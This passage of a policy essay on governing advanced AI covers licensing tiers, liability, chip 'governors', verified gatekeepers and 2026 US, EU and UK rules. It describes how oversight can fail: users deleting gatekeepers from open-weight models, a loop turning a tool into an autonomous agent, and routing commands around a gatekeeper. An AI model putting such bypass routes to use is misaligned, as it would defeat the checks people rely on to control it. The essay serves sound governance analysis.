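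Enforcement would begin in the United States. The government would ask companies to stop any training run above the tier 4 limit, then create a register of all runs above 10^25 operations. Groups of fast chips that can perform more than 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 of the chips in the treaty example, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". America, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency to receive the same reports. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. The agency could lower the limits as methods improved, or raise them if developers could offer provable guarantees.

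Aguirre also wants the law to give companies a financial reason to cooperate before the licensing system is ready. The developer of a tier 3 system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even without proof that the developer had been careless. A company could return to the ordinary rules by showing an approved body that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe.

Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10bn of harm, and victims could prove carelessness in a quarter of cases. The developer's expected yearly cost is £10m under strict liability and £2.5m if victims must prove carelessness. An approved guarantee that moves the developer from the first rule to the second therefore saves it £7.5m a year, even if the risk stays the same. But a company worth £1bn can't pay more than that, which cuts the saving to £750,000. Liability therefore gives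 companies the least incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the largest disasters. Aguirre accepts that liability can't replace regulation, and he would let judges halt dangerous work and hold executives personally responsible for gross negligence.

### Would customers choose the provable system?

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he objects to treating this as an alternative to making general AI safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming other methods at the tasks it does best, so he thinks people would keep using learned systems for those tasks and someone would still have to deal with the risks.

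A hypothetical bank illustrates the problem. Criminals attempt £100m of fraud against it each year. A set of written rules that anyone can verify would stop 70% of it, and a neural network would stop 95%. Choosing the rules would cost the bank £25m a year, so it will choose the network unless the law forbids it.

The bank could also put the network behind a gatekeeper, a short verified program. The network would flag suspicious payments, and the program would ensure that the network never froze an account for more than an hour without a person's approval. The bank would keep most of the £25m. A general assistant would be much harder to control this way.

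His other objection concerns "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves the decisions to people. A short loop of code can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next command and sending the answer to a robot. Bengio's group gave a similar warning about Scientist AI.

Aguirre's definitions account for this. He counts a system as autonomous if somebody can easily make it carry out long tasks, and as passive only if it would remain very limited after modest changes. A general tool with expert abilities therefore belongs in tier 3 even before anyone has written the loop. This closes the loophole but greatly shrinks the category of safe tools, and Aguirre says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Tool AI is a more stable idea for narrow systems. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, will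 still do only that if someone puts it in a loop.

A gatekeeper can also limit the agent that the loop creates, as long as every command has to pass through it. But a user who controls the robot could avoid the gatekeeper by connecting the tool directly to the robot. The gatekeeper must therefore be somewhere the user can't bypass it, such as inside the robot or on a chip that enforces the rules.

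### Rivals, open models and time

Keep The Future Human argues that people would lose little by waiting to build more general AI systems. Narrower tools could speed up medicine and science, and people could still build the general systems later if they learned to do it safely. This makes sense for humanity as a whole, but a company that waits alone may lose its customers and still have to live with whatever its rivals build.

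Companies send mixed signals about whether they want a rule that binds everyone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among American lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than a rival bill and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. But Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript in which the British prime minister tells MPs that people in the leading AI companies believe governments need to intervene. Both accounts can be right, because a company may sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still lobby for ones that constrain it little.

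Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, make agreement even harder. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A user with the weights can delete a software gatekeeper. Aguirre would not exempt open models, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. He would restrict the release of dangerous models and use chips to enforce limits on the largest ones, but neither measure can recall a model already downloaded.

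Laws also take a long time to make. The EU's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was first proposed. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. Requiring proofs for general systems would take a law, a regulator and a scientific breakthrough, and all three could come too late.

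Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem of time with a portfolio of methods, in which developers would begin with tests and add stronger guarantees as these mature. This is a good plan for research, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should accept weaker evidence or forbid a dangerous system if the strong methods aren't ready. ARIA has already lost confidence that governments and companies will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

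### What the law required in December 2026

American developers mostly faced voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord that carries no penalties. In early December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). By the end of December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each have to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January.

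An outside auditor is better than a company that checks only itself. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to keep the contract. The auditor can also monitor a model without stating how likely it is to cause a disaster.

Three proposals in Congress go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ over who does the checking:

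- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, also called for incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but no company could release an advanced model without approval. This is the closest of the three to the licences Aguirre wants.
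- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also require a company to state how fast its models' abilities will grow, or how many resources it will put into developing them, and then to stay within those limits. Such limits are easier to check than a risk of harm, because inspectors can count chips, but meeting them doesn't establish that a model is safe. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

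The EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to provoke failures, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations. For high-risk uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, developers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, which the act doesn't quantify. Some of these systems need an outside assessment, while developers assess many others themselves. A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

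Britain has no law specifically for the safety of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute can test models only if their developers cooperate, and it can't stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in this arrangement. It wants the government to define acceptable harms and thresholds of risk, gain legal access to models, require independent verification, and be able to restrict or halt the use of models. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

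The committee's summary lists an "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" among the gaps, but the relevant chapter is headed "Pre-release safety evidence", and evidence of this kind could consist of tests rather than formal proofs. The committee does agree with Dalrymple and colleagues that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, and it would give those decisions to a government accountable to Parliament. A threshold set in this way could later serve as a safety specification, if anyone could write it formally and verify a system against it.

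On 30 November the prime minister announced four principles, including human control at every level and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the companies. Byrne, who chairs the committee, pointed out to him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Independent experts are much less useful to the public if the company decides what they may publish.

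The United States and China have agreed on less. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", a promise too general for inspectors to check.

| Law or proposal | Tests or monitoring | Independent review | Quantitative guarantee |
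|---|---|---|---|
| US accord (voluntary) | Yes | Auditors hired by the companies | None announced |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Independent organisations | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | Independent organisations, with approval before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Government evaluators | Limits on growth in abilities, but none reported on risk |
| EU AI Act (law, partly delayed) | Yes | For some high-risk systems | No |
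| UK committee's recommendations | Yes | Yes | Thresholds of risk, but no formal proof specified |
| US–China talks | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Governments have moved towards independent review, and some lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof to developers. None of them has adopted the central demand of Guaranteed Safe AI, a checkable bound on the probability of harm. The American bills could still allow it. A regulator with the power to set standards can begin with tests and require a stronger guarantee for, say, a water-pump controller once the tools exist.

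### Who would control the gate?

The power to block unsafe programs could also be used to block inconvenient ones. A government might decide that an encrypted messaging service is unsafe, or refuse a licence to a company that supports the opposition. A large AI developer might persuade the regulator to adopt a standard that only its own systems can meet. Stronger enforcement increases the danger, because people can ignore a bad rule while they challenge it in court, but not if every powerful chip blocks their program.

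A regulator can also lose its independence while keeping its legal status. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. The proposed laws would give the Commerce Department much more power over AI, so the president's influence over its experts would matter more.

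Aguirre suggests that several governors could share control of the chips, with permission requiring signatures from a set number of them. Suppose three of five governors have to sign, and each has a 10% chance of coming under the control of somebody who wants to abuse the system. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three do is less than 1%. But if all five answer to the same president, it rises to 10%. The governors therefore need different employers, sources of money and, for an international system, governments.

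Sharing control can make it slower to stop a dangerous system. A law could allow any one governor to order a halt for a few days and require three to extend it. A corrupt governor could then cause a short interruption but couldn't shut down a competitor for good.

Limiting what regulators can see would also help. The chips that Aguirre proposes, like those of Petrie and colleagues, could report on computation without revealing the data or the models. That works well for enforcing a simple cap on computation. A regulator that has to judge a safety case needs to know much more about the system, so it also needs to follow secrecy rules, publish the reasons for its decisions and answer to a court that can overturn them.

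Keep The Future Human also proposes ways to spread the benefits of AI, since a licensing system could leave a few approved companies with most of the profits. Governments could develop AI for public use, make companies pay the people whose data they train on, or hold shares in the largest companies and distribute the dividends. AI assistants could have a legal duty to put their users' interests first, as lawyers do with their clients. These measures would give more people a share of the gains and might make the licensed companies less dominant, but they wouldn't stop a government from abusing its power to refuse a licence.
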